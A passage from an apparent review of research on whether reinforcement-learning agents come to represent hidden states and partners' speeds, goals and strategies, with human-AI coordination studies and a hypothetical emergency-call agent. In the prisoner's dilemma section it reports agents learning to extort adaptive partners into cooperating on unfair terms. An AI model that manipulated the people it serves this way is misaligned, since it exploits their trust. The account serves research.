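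Lambrechts and colleagues studied that harder case in a T-shaped maze. A sign at the entrance shows whether treasure lies up or down at the far end of a corridor, and the agent has to remember it for 50 or 100 steps. The agent earns 4 points for finding the treasure and loses 0.1 for bumping into a wall. The researchers trained five kinds of recurrent network to estimate the return from each action, and measured how many bits of information the memory shared with the exact belief. As training progressed, this information and the agents' return generally rose together, with a correlation of 0.82 in the shorter maze. No network with less than 5 bits achieved the maximum return in that maze.

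A network could exceed 5 bits and still have lost the information from the sign, because about 5.7 of the full belief's roughly 6.7 bits concern the agent's position in the corridor and only one concerns the treasure. The correlation also doesn't show that better beliefs caused the higher returns, since training could improve both. But the pattern recurred when Lambrechts and colleagues made movement random, and in a mountain-climbing task where the agent received only its approximate altitude and, in one version, no information about which way it was facing.

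Hennig, Romero Pinto and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of belief-like representations through reinforcement learning*, isolated the route through predicted return. Their networks took no actions. They received a simulated odour, usually followed by a reward 1.2 to 2.8 seconds later, and learned to estimate future reward from the error

$$\delta_t=r_t+\gamma\hat V_{t+1}-\hat V_t$$

where $\hat V_t$ is the current estimate. In one version, 10% of trials had no reward, so after an odour the network couldn't be sure whether one was coming. A linear readout of the trained networks' activity explained 67% of the variance in the exact beliefs, up from 41% before training. In the version where reward always came, the figures were 61% and 38%.

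The figures before training matter as much as the gains. A random recurrent network already retains traces of its inputs for some time. This probably gives training something to build on, but it also lets a probe find belief-like information in a network that has learned nothing. Mikulik and colleagues saw the same effect in their lever tasks. Hennig and colleagues could estimate future reward well by training only the final readout of a network with suitable random starting weights.

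The trained networks did stand out in how their activity changed over time. An ideal observer who smells the odour should give up on a reward soon after the latest time it could arrive, 14 time steps after the odour. Networks trained with occasional reward omissions largely did so, while the best of the random networks took about 200 steps to settle. Networks trained without omissions had never needed to give up, and they all took longer to settle than any network trained with omissions. Training therefore shaped how the activity changed as well as what an observer could read from it.

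The most elaborate example is *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents* (2023), which Mon-Williams and colleagues cite as a precedent for partner modelling. Wijmans, Savva and colleagues trained agents to reach a given point in simulated replicas of real houses. The agents sensed only their own movement, and earned reward for progress towards the goal and for reaching it. In unfamiliar houses they succeeded 95.1% of the time, but almost never when the researchers removed their memory. A linear probe detected with 98% accuracy whether the last move had ended in a collision, although the agents had no collision sensor.

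Wijmans and colleagues then copied an agent's final memory into a second agent and sent it between the same two points. The second agent took shortcuts, and its path efficiency was 13 percentage points higher than that of a similar agent that started with an empty memory. Memory from an untrained network that was moved along the original path gave no benefit. The researchers could also reconstruct floor plans from the trained memory, which overlapped the true plan by 32.5% on average, compared with 12.5% for the untrained memory. The transplant is stronger evidence than the floor plans because it shows that an agent can use the information to act. But the second agent had been trained to use the copied memory, so the experiment doesn't establish how the original agent used it.

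Later work has kept to similar tasks. In *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* (2026), agents saw one of three possible values only at the first step, and a linear probe recovered it perfectly at all ten steps of the episode. Retaining one value is much easier than adding up weak evidence. *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation* (2025) compares agents trained only on reward with agents that also have modules for predicting what comes next, which is an auxiliary objective. As its title indicates, it argues that prediction improves the match with the ideal belief. If that is right, task reward alone leaves some of the belief unlearned.

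### Where the process breaks down

To accumulate evidence, a network has to hold it in memory. When Mikulik and colleagues replaced the LSTM with a network that saw only the last few steps, performance fell dramatically. Lengthening the window to the whole episode almost restored performance in some tasks but not in others. The blind navigators performed better the more past steps they could draw on, up to about a thousand. Even a gated network may fail to learn to use its memory over long gaps. In the T-shaped maze, the LSTM struggled when the corridor was 50 steps long, and at 100 steps the GRU struggled too.

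A memory can also last long enough but record too little. *Meta-Cognitive Memory Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) considers language-model agents that compress their history into a summary $m$, so their belief can only be $P(s\mid m)$. Suppose the emergency-call agent's summary says only that the caller has hesitated at least once. After three replies, this is true of 93.6% of callers in danger and 87.5% of the others, so the odds of danger rise only from 0.25 to 0.27. The odds would never get high enough to justify sending an ambulance, however long the call lasted.

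Reward can be too rare or noisy for the network to learn the update. An agent wandering at random would seldom reach the end of a long corridor, so Lambrechts and colleagues biased its exploratory moves towards that end. In the emergency calls, the advantage of dispatching after three straight hesitations is only 0.22 points, while the returns from individual calls range from 0 to 10. The agent would need roughly 2,000 such calls with each action before the difference reached two standard errors. If designers learned the outcome of only one call in ten, the agent would need ten times as many calls.

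Training with too little variety teaches an agent to memorise. When Wijmans and colleagues trained an agent in a single house with fixed coordinates, it memorised the shortest routes, and it succeeded every time in that house but never in a new one. Likewise, an emergency-call agent trained on fifty recorded callers could recognise each one from the opening words and memorise the right action, without learning anything about hesitation.

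Even training on varied callers only prepares the agent for people like them. According to *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022), agents trained to optimality this way treat new situations as if they already knew the uncertainties involved. Suppose no caller in training had a stammer. A new caller who stammers might hesitate before every reply, and the agent would send an ambulance after the third one. It would treat the hesitations as ordinary evidence of danger because its training gave it no reason to represent another explanation.

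Training favours only the distinctions that help an agent earn reward. The blind navigators' memories retained little about detours that had led nowhere. When Lambrechts and colleagues added irrelevant variables to their tasks, the agents' memories came to hold less information about these during training and more about the relevant ones. Hennig and colleagues found that networks with two units could estimate future reward accurately in a task with 25 underlying states, but their activity matched the full belief poorly. Wijmans and colleagues found no convincing evidence of maps in agents that could see, perhaps because sight allowed an easier solution. An emergency-call agent with an easier way to reach the right decision may likewise never form much of a belief about the caller.

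This pruning is far from complete. When the maze had four irrelevant variables, the memory still contained more information about them at the end of training than about the relevant ones, because there was much more to know about them. So if a caller's fear doesn't affect the right decision, the agent's memory may or may not retain information about it.

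## What agents learn about artificial partners

Artificial partners suit experiments on what task reward teaches an agent about others, because the experimenter chooses how the partners differ and so knows the differences exactly. A programmer can slow down a simulated cook by a known amount, but nobody can look up how frightened a human caller was. The experimenter also decides whether the differences affect the reward and which partners the agent meets in training.

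### Where a partner is heading

*Do Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Model Intentions?*, a 2018 workshop paper expanded in 2022, describes an early experiment of this kind. Three agents move on a flat surface with three landmarks. At each of 25 time steps, the team loses points for the distance from each landmark to its nearest agent and for any collisions. The team does best with one agent on each landmark, but the agents cannot communicate to decide who goes where. Each agent observes its own position and velocity and the relative positions of the landmarks and the other two agents, 14 numbers in all. Its network has no memory, so it chooses each move using only its current observation.

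After 100,000 episodes of training, the researchers froze the agents and recorded another 4,000 episodes. They then trained linear probes to predict, from one agent's internal activity, which landmark each other agent would end up covering. Guessing would succeed 33% of the time. Probes on the first of the network's two hidden layers were right 55% to 80% of the time (50% to 70% in the 2018 version), and they improved as the episode went on. Probes on the second layer did worse, and probes on the raw observations did little better than guessing.

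The network computes its first layer from the observations, so that layer can't contain any information they lack. But a linear probe on the observations can only add up weighted coordinates, so it can't work out which landmark is closest to a partner. The first layer had already done some of this computation. The probes beat chance even at the first time step, and the researchers suggest that the agents may assume everyone heads for the nearest landmark.

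Some of this might happen without any training, because a layer with random weights also mixes the coordinates, which can make distances easier for a linear probe to read. The researchers compared the first layer with the observations and actions, but not with the same layer before training. During training, the critic had access to all three agents' data, which may also have helped. The researchers doubt that the training method mattered much, but they tested only variants of one method.

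Their explanation for the probes' errors fits the earlier argument about the value of information. An agent heading for a landmark only needs to know whether that landmark will be free, not which partner will go to which of the other two. If an agent's activity revealed only its own destination, a probe could still rule out that landmark for each partner and guess between the other two. It would be right half the time in episodes where the agents end up on three different landmarks. So 50% is a better baseline than 33% for judging whether an agent represents a particular partner's plan, and the lower end of the reported range is only just above 50%.

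### Habits that replace inference

Under the standard training method, each agent developed a favourite landmark, so the agents hardly needed to watch each other. In one run, among the episodes that ended with one agent on each landmark, the third agent took the third landmark 99% of the time, and the other two took their own favourites about 75% of the time. A probe could score well on these agents by always predicting the favourite. The researchers therefore took the figures above from a version in which they shuffled the order of the agents in every episode, so that a partner's place in the list of observations no longer indicated its habits.

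To measure how much the habits hurt performance, the researchers paired a trained agent with two partners that each went straight to a fixed landmark, called "Sheldon" agents after a television character who insists on always sitting in the same spot. In the run just described, the first agent and its fixed partners covered all three landmarks in 65% of episodes when its favourite was free, but in only 3% when the third landmark was free. With the partners it had trained with, the figure was 48%. An agent that tracked where its partners were going should have coped easily with partners this predictable.

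The researchers tried three changes to the training method. Averaged over five training runs, the agents covered all the landmarks in these shares of episodes:

| Training | With familiar partners | With fixed-landmark partners |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 55% | 31% |
| Several versions of each agent | 61% | 30% |
| One network shared by all three | 33% | 38% |
| Shuffled order | 43% | 40% |

Training several versions of each agent, which was meant to provide more varied partners, didn't help agents with fixed partners. The versions still developed favourite landmarks, so the extra partners did little to challenge an agent's assumptions. Shuffling challenged those assumptions and nearly closed the gap between familiar and unfamiliar partners. But the shuffled agents still collided about ten times as often with fixed partners as with familiar ones, perhaps because they had come to rely on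 partners that got out of the way.

Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, found a similar weakness in a task where two agents have to meet at one of two goals. They trained some agents by self-play, where each agent is partnered with a copy of itself, and moved the goals around during training. These agents did well with new goal positions. But when the partner was also new, they scored about half as much as an agent that had trained with a population of different partners. Moving the goals had not stopped the self-play agents from learning conventions about where to meet that new partners didn't share.

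### A partner's speed

Mon-Williams and colleagues trained agents to play Overcooked with partners that worked at different speeds. In the game, two cooks share a kitchen of at most five by five tiles and earn a reward for each soup they deliver. The partner runs on two ready-made networks, one for placing ingredients and one for serving, and the researchers set how many time steps it waits between actions on each job. One partner might be quick with onions but slow with bowls. The researchers drew each wait from 1, 2, 3, 4, 7 and 9 in training, and from 0, 2, 3, 8 and 10 in testing. The agent never observes these numbers. It has a GRU for memory and can press a button to choose which job the partner does.

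With the test partners, this agent delivered more soup than a network without memory, and more than a recurrent network trained with a single partner. It was also better at giving partners the job they were faster at. Most of the test partners were new to it, though waits of 2 and 3 occur in both the training and test sets. For each kitchen and type of agent, the researchers trained five copies from different random starting points and kept the one with the highest return, so the results show what this training can produce but not how reliably.

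The researchers then trained linear probes to recover the partner's speed at each job from the agent's memory, averaged over the episode so far. At the start of an episode, when the agent had not yet seen the partner do anything, the probes did no better than probes trained on random numbers. Their accuracy then rose, most of all for the agent that had trained with varied partners.

The researchers tested the probes on new episodes but not on new partners. For each of 46 partners, they used 16 episodes to train a probe and 4 to test it. A probe could therefore have succeeded by recognising individual partners, even if the memory had no orderly scale from slow to fast. However, a two-dimensional map of the memory's contents suggests some order, because it showed clear structure when coloured by how much faster the partner was at one job than the other.

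Another experiment changed the partner without warning. The researchers trained a separate agent in episodes of 600 steps, each with a 50% chance of a switch partway through to a partner with the opposite strengths. In testing, the switch always came at step 300. Soup production fell and then recovered as the agent moved the partner from mostly preparing ingredients to mostly serving. The agent's memory also became more like it was with partners of the new type. An agent that kept its first impression of the partner could not have adapted this way. But revising that impression had earned more reward in training, because half of the episodes included a switch.

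The agent might also do this without estimating speeds. It could give the partner a job, track how quickly soup came out, and change the job when production dropped. This rule needs some memory of recent events. It would lead to much the same assignments, so, like the cue rule for broken speech, it might earn just as much reward.

### Control over the partner

The study's most surprising result came from an agent that trained with the full range of partners but could not use the button to control its partner's job. Probes recovered the partner's speed from this agent's memory much less accurately than from the original agent's, and less accurately even than from that of the agent trained with a single partner.

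An agent should gain more from knowing a partner's strengths if it controls what the partner does. Suppose the emergency-call agent is dealing with a cardiac arrest and a bystander can either do chest compressions or fetch a defibrillator. Half of bystanders add 8 points to the return if they do compressions and 2 if they fetch the defibrillator, and for the other half these values are reversed. An agent that gives everyone the same job gains 5 points on average, while one that knows each bystander's strengths can assign the better job and gain 8. If bystanders instead choose by tossing a coin, they add 5 points on average whether or not the agent knows their strengths, so the knowledge doesn't raise the return unless it changes the agent's own actions.

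This explains why removing the button should weaken the modelling, but not why the agent should end up below one that had met only a single partner. One possible explanation is that when the partner's speed changes from episode to episode but the best action mostly stays the same, training favours a memory that responds alike to fast and slow partners. Information about irrelevant variables similarly declined during training in the maze experiments by Lambrechts and colleagues. The single-partner agent never had a chance to learn to ignore speed, so when it first met a slow partner, in testing, the unfamiliar pace would have affected its memory. A probe could detect that effect even if the agent had no use for it.

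The difference may also have causes other than the usefulness of the information. For the agent without the button, the researchers apparently changed the partner's job halfway through each episode, so until then the agent had seen the partner at only one job. An agent with the button could try the partner at both jobs early on. And if an agent assigns jobs according to speed, the partner's current job is a clue to its speed, so a memory that merely recorded recent events in the kitchen would help the probe. A cleaner test would impose the job assignments chosen by an agent with the button on the partner of an agent without it, so that both agents had similar evidence. For now, the link between having control and holding more information about the partner is better supported than any explanation of it.

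A partner's skill can also matter when the agent controls only its own actions. Mon-Williams and colleagues made their agent wait 2 steps between actions because a faster agent learned a policy that ignored the partner, presumably because it could do most of the cooking itself. In their last experiment, the partner only prepared ingredients, and its skill depended on how often it acted at random. The agent could adapt only by changing its own share of the work. It was also "blind", which meant it could observe its own position, its orientation and what it was holding, but not the partner or the rest of the kitchen. With new partners, a blind agent that had trained with a variety of partners delivered an average of 9.43 soups per episode. A recurrent agent that had trained with one partner delivered 5.8, and an agent without memory delivered 1.08.

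The comparison with 5.8 is more informative, because an agent that sees only its own square and remembers nothing can barely cook with anyone. Mon-Williams and colleagues conclude that the blind agents developed internal models of their partners, but they support this with soup counts rather than probes. Each test partner acted at random either at most 10% or at least 90% of the time, so the agent only had to distinguish a helpful partner from a nearly useless one. It might have done so by trying to collect soup and detecting whether its bowl was still empty.

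Zhang and colleagues give a sharper example of an agent adjusting its actions to a partner's skill. The partners in Overcooked were other trained agents, saved at an early, middle or late stage of training, so they differed in what they did as well as in how fast they worked. The researchers compared what the agent did with different partners in one kitchen situation, where it was holding an onion. With a late-stage partner, it usually put the onion in the nearest pot, but with an early-stage partner it tended to take the onion to another pot, where it would complete a soup. The situation was the same, so the difference must have come from the agent's record of earlier events. This is better evidence than an average return that the agent used what it had learned about its partner, although the researchers chose the situation as an illustration.

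A linear probe could also recover the partner's training stage from the agent's internal activity, with increasing accuracy as the episode went on. It could not do this for an agent trained by self-play. However, Zhang and colleagues had given their agent an auxiliary objective of predicting the kitchen's next state. Since the partner's next move helps determine that state, the objective rewarded the agent for anticipating its partner. The self-play agent had neither this objective nor varied partners, so the comparison can't show which of the two was responsible for the difference.

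Some evidence suggests that the objective was needed. When Zhang and colleagues removed it, performance with unfamiliar artificial partners dropped. They also report that Jha and colleagues had earlier tried to combine varied partners with varied kitchens using standard models and did not get good results. Task reward may be enough when partners differ in two numbers and the kitchen stays the same, but not when everything varies at once.

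### A partner's strategy

The cooks share the agent's goal. A partner with its own interests is harder to predict, because its actions may depend on how the agent treats it. The standard model of this situation is the iterated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or defect. In one recent version, each player earns 1 point in a round if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 2 and the other loses 1.

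The best way to play depends on the partner's strategy. Against a partner that cooperates with the same probability whatever the agent does, defecting earns 1 point more per round than cooperating. Against a partner that starts by cooperating and then copies the agent's previous move, constant defection earns 2 points over 100 rounds, while constant cooperation earns 100. An agent that doesn't know which kind of partner it has can find out only by playing.

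In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained recurrent agents on games of 100 rounds. Each agent played half of its games against another learning agent and half against a simple program with five fixed probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. They drew these probabilities at random and did not tell the agent which kind of partner it had.

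The researchers used two training methods, one of which was a standard method that trains the agent only on reward. The other, which they devised, also trains the network to predict upcoming observations, actions and rewards, and uses these predictions to choose moves. Under both methods, the learning agents came to cooperate with each other, which is unusual because agents that independently pursue their own reward in this game often end up defecting.

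Cooperation collapsed into mutual defection in two variations. In one, the researchers removed the simple programs, so each agent played only against other learners. In the other, they kept the programs but told each agent at the start of every game who its partner was, including the five probabilities if the partner was a program. Agents in this second variation had just as much reason to take account of their partners' strategies, but no longer had to work them out.

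To find out why having to work out a partner's strategy leads to cooperation, Weis and colleagues broke the process into stages. They first trained agents only against the simple programs. These agents learned to adapt within a game, moving towards the best reply to whichever program they faced. The researchers then froze one of these agents and trained a new agent against it. The new agent learned to extort the frozen one by exploiting its tendency to adapt, steering it into cooperating on unfair terms. Under the reward-only method, the extorting agent earned about 1.25 points a round, more than it would have earned from mutual cooperation.

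Finally, the researchers trained two extorting agents against each other. Each pressured the other to cooperate, and training reinforced the resulting cooperation over repeated games. In the full experiment, the simple programs keep agents adaptable, which leaves them open to this pressure from other learners. However, this last stage was unreliable under the reward-only method. Pairs of agents moved towards cooperation at first, but some later fell back into mutual defection, depending on their random starting points.

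Weis and colleagues use "inference" to mean that an agent identifies its partner's strategy from the history of the game and adapts to it. They studied the agent's play but did not probe its memory, so their results leave open whether the memory contains anything like an estimate of the five probabilities. An agent could do well without one by testing how the partner responds to a defection and then continuing with whatever earns more reward. The partner's strategy is also only a rule for responding to past moves, with no belief or desire behind it. Telling agents who their partners were changed the outcome. This is good evidence that adapting to unidentified partners matters for cooperation, but it isn't evidence about how the agents adapt.

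The extortion result points to a risk for agents that serve people, because a person can steer an agent that adapts to them. If the emergency-call agent responds faster to callers who sound worse, a caller can get a faster response by exaggerating.

### Comparing the experiments

The four studies differ in what the agents could have inferred, what training scored and what changed between episodes.

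| Study | Inferred about the partner | Scored in training | Varied in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Do Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Model Intentions?* | Which landmark it will end on | Distances and collisions, with a critic that saw every agent's data | Positions and, for the main probe results, the order of the agents |
| Mon-Williams and colleagues | Speed at two jobs, or how often it acts at random | Soups, with early rewards for steps towards a soup | The partner's skill |
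| Zhang and colleagues | How far its own training had progressed | Soups and predictions of the next state | Partners and kitchens |
| Weis and colleagues | Its rule for cooperating | Points in the game and, under one method, predictions | Random rules and other learning agents |

Only the experiments by Mon-Williams and colleagues and the reward-only agents of Weis and colleagues strictly meet the condition of training on task reward alone. Together, they suggest that variety among partners is necessary but not enough for an agent to learn about its partner. The cooking agent that had both varied partners and a button carried more information about its partner than the agent without a button, which had less use for the variety, or the agent with a button but only one training partner. In the prisoner's dilemma, the agents that knew their partners' identities had varied partners and a reason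 to treat them differently, but the experimenters supplied those identities, so the agents didn't have to infer them.

None of the four studies altered an agent's memory to see whether its treatment of a partner changed, as a gridworld replication did in 2026. Mon-Williams and colleagues suggest giving a new agent the memory of one that has already worked with the same partner, a transplant like the one Wijmans and colleagues performed on blind navigators. They also acknowledge that they used only one game and studied fairly simple representations. No partner in these experiments held a mistaken belief that the agent had to distinguish from the truth. Even agents trained to take another's perspective have to work out only what the other can see.

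The cooking and landmark partners also shared the agent's goal, and *Do Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Model Intentions?* points out that agents with a shared goal have no incentive to deceive each other. A slow cook is slow with every onion, so each action is reliable evidence of its speed. A caller who plays down their pain gives misleading evidence, and an agent trained only with partners like these cooks would never have had to allow for that.

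## When the principal is a real person

The artificial cooks and prisoner's-dilemma players were the agent's partners, but a caller is its principal, and she usually knows something the agent can learn only from what she says and does. In *Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist*, Woodward, Finn and Hausman (2019) trained assistants for a simple version of this situation and then tested them with people.

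### An assistant that has to learn the goal

A principal and an assistant move around a five-by-five grid containing ten objects of two kinds. In each episode, one kind is the target. Either player can collect an object by stepping onto it, and both players then gain 1 point if it is a target or lose 1 point if it isn't. The episode ends after ten steps. Only the principal sees which kind is the target. The assistant doesn't see the score during the episode either, so it has to work out the target from the principal's movements.

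During training, a second recurrent network plays the principal. Both networks learn only from the shared score, so the training meets the strict condition. The researchers trained ten pairs for each version of the task and tested them on 100 new arrangements of objects. In one version the principal moved without penalty, and in another each of its moves took 0.4 points off the shared score.

| Assistant | Score when the principal moves freely | Score when each move costs 0.4 |
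|---|---|---|
| None (principal alone) | 4.0 | 1.2 |
| Without memory | 4.1 | 2.0 |
| With memory | 4.6 | 3.6 |
| Told the target | 4.9 | 4.0 |

An assistant that can't tell which kind of object is the target gains nothing on average by collecting objects, because it is as likely to lose a point as to earn one. When the principal could move without penalty, the assistant without memory never collected anything, although it moved on 80% of steps. Memory closed about 60% of the gap between that assistant and one that knew the target from the start, and 80% when the principal's moves were penalized. The assistant contributed 1.3 of the 4.6 points without the penalty and 3.2 of the 3.6 points with it.

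A goal is closer to what people usually mean by a mental state than a cook's speed is. But this goal has only two possible values, and an assistant could often succeed with the rule "collect whatever the principal collects first". Woodward and colleagues showed that the assistant uses the principal's earlier behaviour, but they did not probe its memory to find out what it stores about the goal.

### Following, asking and standing still

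In another version, each player saw only the neighbouring squares, and all the objects lay around the edge of the grid. The assistant learned to stay close to the principal until one of the principal's actions revealed the target, then leave to collect objects by itself. Staying close earned no points directly but gave the assistant information it could use later.

The researchers also produced something like a question and answer. They put a single object in a small L-shaped corridor, deducted 0.1 points for each of the principal's moves, and told the assistant in half of the episodes whether to collect the object. When it wasn't told, the assistant stepped into the principal's view. The principal then moved until it could see the object, and took one more step towards it only if the assistant should collect it. The assistant earned 0.5 points per episode, the maximum possible if the object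 was a target half the time. But there were only eight possible tasks, and the researchers used the same eight for training and testing.

This exchange relied on timing. When the assistant already knew to leave the object alone, it still moved into view, but later in the episode, and the principal did not respond. A person would have no way of knowing that a late arrival was not a question.

*Training an Interactive Helper* (2019) reports a simpler experiment by the same researchers, in which the principal's signal is even easier to misread. Objects appeared one at a time at alternate ends of a row of five squares, and the principal lost 0.1 points whenever it moved. If the first object was a target, the principal collected it. If it wasn't, the principal stood still, and the helper treated this as evidence that the other kind was the target. The pair averaged 9.29 points, compared with 5.99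 for a principal trained alone, and the principal moved about 4 times per episode instead of 29. A human principal might stand still because she is thinking or hasn't noticed the object.

### Ten people take over

For the human test, the objects were lemons and plums, and the players saw the grid as an image from above. Training on images was unstable, so Woodward and colleagues added a network that estimated the value of the situation from both players' memories, including the principal's knowledge of the target. Like the critic in the study of intentions, this network was used only during training.

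Ten participants who knew nothing about the research each played 20 games with one of ten trained assistants and 20 games alone, in random order.

| Players | Total score | From the principal | From the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial principal with assistant | 4.6 | 2.6 | 2.0 |
| Person with assistant | 4.2 | 2.9 | 1.3 |
| Person with assistant, without wrong-object episodes | 4.7 | 2.8 | 1.9 |
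| Person alone | 3.8 | 3.8 | none |

The assistants raised people's scores from 3.8 to 4.2, a statistically significant improvement despite the small number of participants. But people still scored lower with an assistant than the artificial principal did. In 12% of episodes, the assistant collected only the wrong fruit. Without those episodes, people's scores were statistically indistinguishable from the artificial principal's.

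This comparison separates the ability to infer the principal's goal from the ability to coordinate with the principal once the goal is clear, for example by not going after the same lemon. The assistants coordinated about as well with people as with the artificial principal, but they misidentified people's goals more often. The emergency-call agent could fail at either. It might not recognise that a patient is in cardiac arrest, or it might recognise this but give chest-compression instructions faster than the caller can follow.

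The averages imply that people scored only about half a point in the wrong-fruit episodes, where the assistant mistook their goal. That is over three points less than they scored alone. In the other episodes, they scored 0.9 points more than alone. On these figures, an assistant that mistook the goal in more than about a fifth of episodes would be worse than no assistant.

The separation is imperfect. Removing episodes that went badly would raise almost any average, and the researchers didn't report a similar correction for the artificial principal. They also judged whether an inference was mistaken by what the assistant collected, so an assistant that was unsure and collected nothing would not count as mistaken. The participants also had favourable conditions. The instructions explained that the assistant had to learn the correct fruit from them, and they played ten practice games with it.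 A caller in an emergency has no practice calls and may not realise that the agent is drawing conclusions from her pauses.

### Why conventions fail with people

Woodward and colleagues attribute the mistaken inferences to co-adaptation, in which the assistant and the artificial principal adjusted to each other's habits during training. In one version of the task, the two networks usually made their first move in the same direction, but that direction differed between training runs. Any direction works as long as both networks use it, so training on reward does not steer them toward one that a person would expect.

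The emergency-call agent could develop the same problem if it trained with artificial callers that shared its reward and learned alongside it. Suppose these callers learned to signal danger by pausing before their first answer, so that those in danger paused 90% of the time and the others 10% of the time. With the original rewards, dispatching an ambulance after a pause would earn 9.48 points a call. But if real callers, who haven't learned this signal, pause half the time whether or not they are in danger, the same policy would earn 7.4 points, less than the 8 points from asking everyone the standard questions.

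*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) explains why self-play can produce agents that beat people at Go but work badly with them. An opponent's mistake usually helps the agent, but a partner's mistake can hurt it, because the agent may have relied on the partner to do the right thing. In the paper's example, an agent chooses an option worth 8 points if its partner plays well, but gets 1 point when the partner doesn't.

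In one study, 60 people each played Overcooked with one type of agent in five kitchens. Some agents had trained by self-play and others in a population of agents that learned together. A third type had trained largely with a network that imitated recorded human players. It still learned only from the task reward, because the human data was used only to train its partner. It scored higher than the other two types in three kitchens and about the same as the better of them in the other two.

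The self-play agents' habits explain some of the difference. In a kitchen with two pots, they used only one, so they would wait beside it for soup while the person filled the other. In a ring-shaped kitchen, they acted as if everyone would go round in the same direction, and kept colliding with people until the people gave way. But people also learned to work around the agents, which may be why the differences were smaller than in simulation. A good score with a person can therefore partly reflect the person's inferences about the agent.

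In the kitchen, the agents failed at coordination, which had transferred well in the fruit task. The kitchen demands more coordination because two cooks share pots and narrow passages for hundreds of steps, while two fruit collectors can mostly stay apart for their ten steps.

### Varied partners, tested with people

If conventions are the problem, an agent could train with partners whose conventions differ. Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, trained 32 agents separately by self-play and saved untrained, half-trained and fully trained copies of each. A new recurrent agent then learned to cook with all of these copies. The copies were fixed, so only the new agent could adapt.

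In a study with 114 people, this agent delivered more soup with human partners than agents trained by self-play, in a population that learned together, or with an imitation of human players. Participants also preferred it to each of the others, although its lead over the agent trained with the imitation was only just significant (p = 0.047). Training with half-trained and untrained partners, as well as fully trained ones, raised the agent's average from 4.7 to 10.6 deliveries per episode when it played with a network that imitated people.

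The agent may have succeeded without inferring anything about the particular person it was cooking with. In kitchens with two pots, it used them almost equally, as people did, while the other agents strongly favoured one. An even split suits most people, so an agent could learn it as a fixed habit. The fruit task is a better test of inference because no fixed habit works for both a person who wants lemons and a person who wants plums.

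Strouse and colleagues acknowledge that their agents adapt only within one task and don't infer human preferences in general. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) illustrates the problem with a kitchen where onion soup is more efficient, but a person who dislikes onions might make tomato soup. An agent trained only with partners who made the most efficient soup spoils this person's plan, because those partners all had the same goal, even though their skill and habits differed.

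Later studies have varied the training partners' conventions or the kitchens. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) trained an agent with partners chosen for their different conventions. In the ring-shaped kitchen, it was the only agent to exceed the average score of 3.25 that participants achieved with an expert human partner. Jha and colleagues, in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (2025), used self-play across a huge variety of kitchens, and report that the resulting agents cooperated better with people than agents trained with a population of partners. Carroll and colleagues had suggested that self-play might work better if a single agent had to handle many layouts.

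In 2026, Zhang and colleagues compared agents of these kinds with their own agent, which they had trained with varied partners in varied kitchens. Each of 73 participants played with six types of agent in two kitchens that the new agent had never encountered. The new agent scored significantly higher than every other type, and participants rated it more adaptable and less frustrating.

Zhang and colleagues also looked for information about human partners inside the agent. They took the probe they had trained to recognise how far an artificial partner's training had progressed, and applied it to games with people. On average, the people it classed as late-stage partners reported the most experience with Overcooked. The relationship was loose, and self-reported experience is only a rough measure of skill, but the result suggests that some of what the agent had learned about artificial partners'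 skill carried over to people. It doesn't show that task reward alone is enough for an agent to learn this, because this agent was also trained on an auxiliary objective.

### Simulated people in conversation

Developers of language-model assistants face the same problem when they train with simulated users. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) compared a language model instructed to play a user with the same model after further training on what real users had written. Each simulated user had an intent hidden from the assistant, such as getting a text rewritten concisely. Other language models, which saw the intent, scored each conversation.

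With the role-played user, training raised the assistant's average score from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100. But this improvement disappeared when 283 people chose between pairs of assistants while working on writing tasks. They preferred the assistant trained with the role-played user to the original only 50.6% of the time, indistinguishable from chance. They preferred the assistant trained with the more realistic simulator 58.1% of the time over the original and 57.3% of the time over the one trained with the role-played user.

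Suh and colleagues attribute the failure to role-played users being too cooperative and predictable, whereas real users skip steps, rephrase things confusingly and get frustrated. However, participants often explained their choices by the length, layout or naturalness of a reply, so they may have preferred the second assistant as much for its style as for how well it inferred what they wanted.

Other projects have tested their assistants less thoroughly with people. *UserRL* (2025) used five computer-science PhD students and calls the test preliminary. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) reports that its simplified procedure was vulnerable to data leakage.

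Simulated users can also differ from people in how much they talk. *Interactive Visual Gym* (2026) found that simulated users in a cooking simulator spoke to assistants much more often than human participants did, perhaps because the software repeatedly prompted them to consider speaking. An emergency-call agent trained with such talkative callers would have little experience of silence, and might misjudge a caller who is too ill or too embarrassed to say much.

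## Language models trained by reinforcement in conversation

A language model has already learned from human writing before reinforcement begins, so the reward may have contributed nothing to what it can infer about a caller afterwards. Suppose the emergency-call agent is a language model that, after reinforcement, sends ambulances to many callers who play down their symptoms. Reinforcement may have taught it to recognise hidden danger, or strengthened an ability it already had. Or the model may already have been able to recognise that these callers were in danger, and reinforcement only taught it to send the ambulance.

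To separate these possibilities, an experimenter can give the same recorded calls to copies of the model from before and after reinforcement, train a probe on each to predict which callers were in danger, and compare what the two copies do. With invented figures, and a probe that would be right half the time by guessing, the results might look like this:

| Effect of reinforcement | Probe accuracy before and after | Callers in hidden danger sent an ambulance, before and after |
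|---|---|---|
| Adds the inference | 50%, 80% | 10%, 60% |
| Strengthens it | 65%, 80% | 10%, 60% |
| Teaches the model to act on it | 80%, 80% | 10%, 60% |

The behaviour is the same in every row, so the ambulances alone can't show what reinforcement did. The probes can help if both copies receive exactly the same text. The experimenter should also train a third copy for just as long with a reward that doesn't depend on the caller's condition, to check whether any further training would have the same effect. They could also push each copy's internal activity towards the pattern for danger. If this changes the decision more after reinforcement than before, reinforcement has made the decision depend more on that information.

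### What models can do without training on the task

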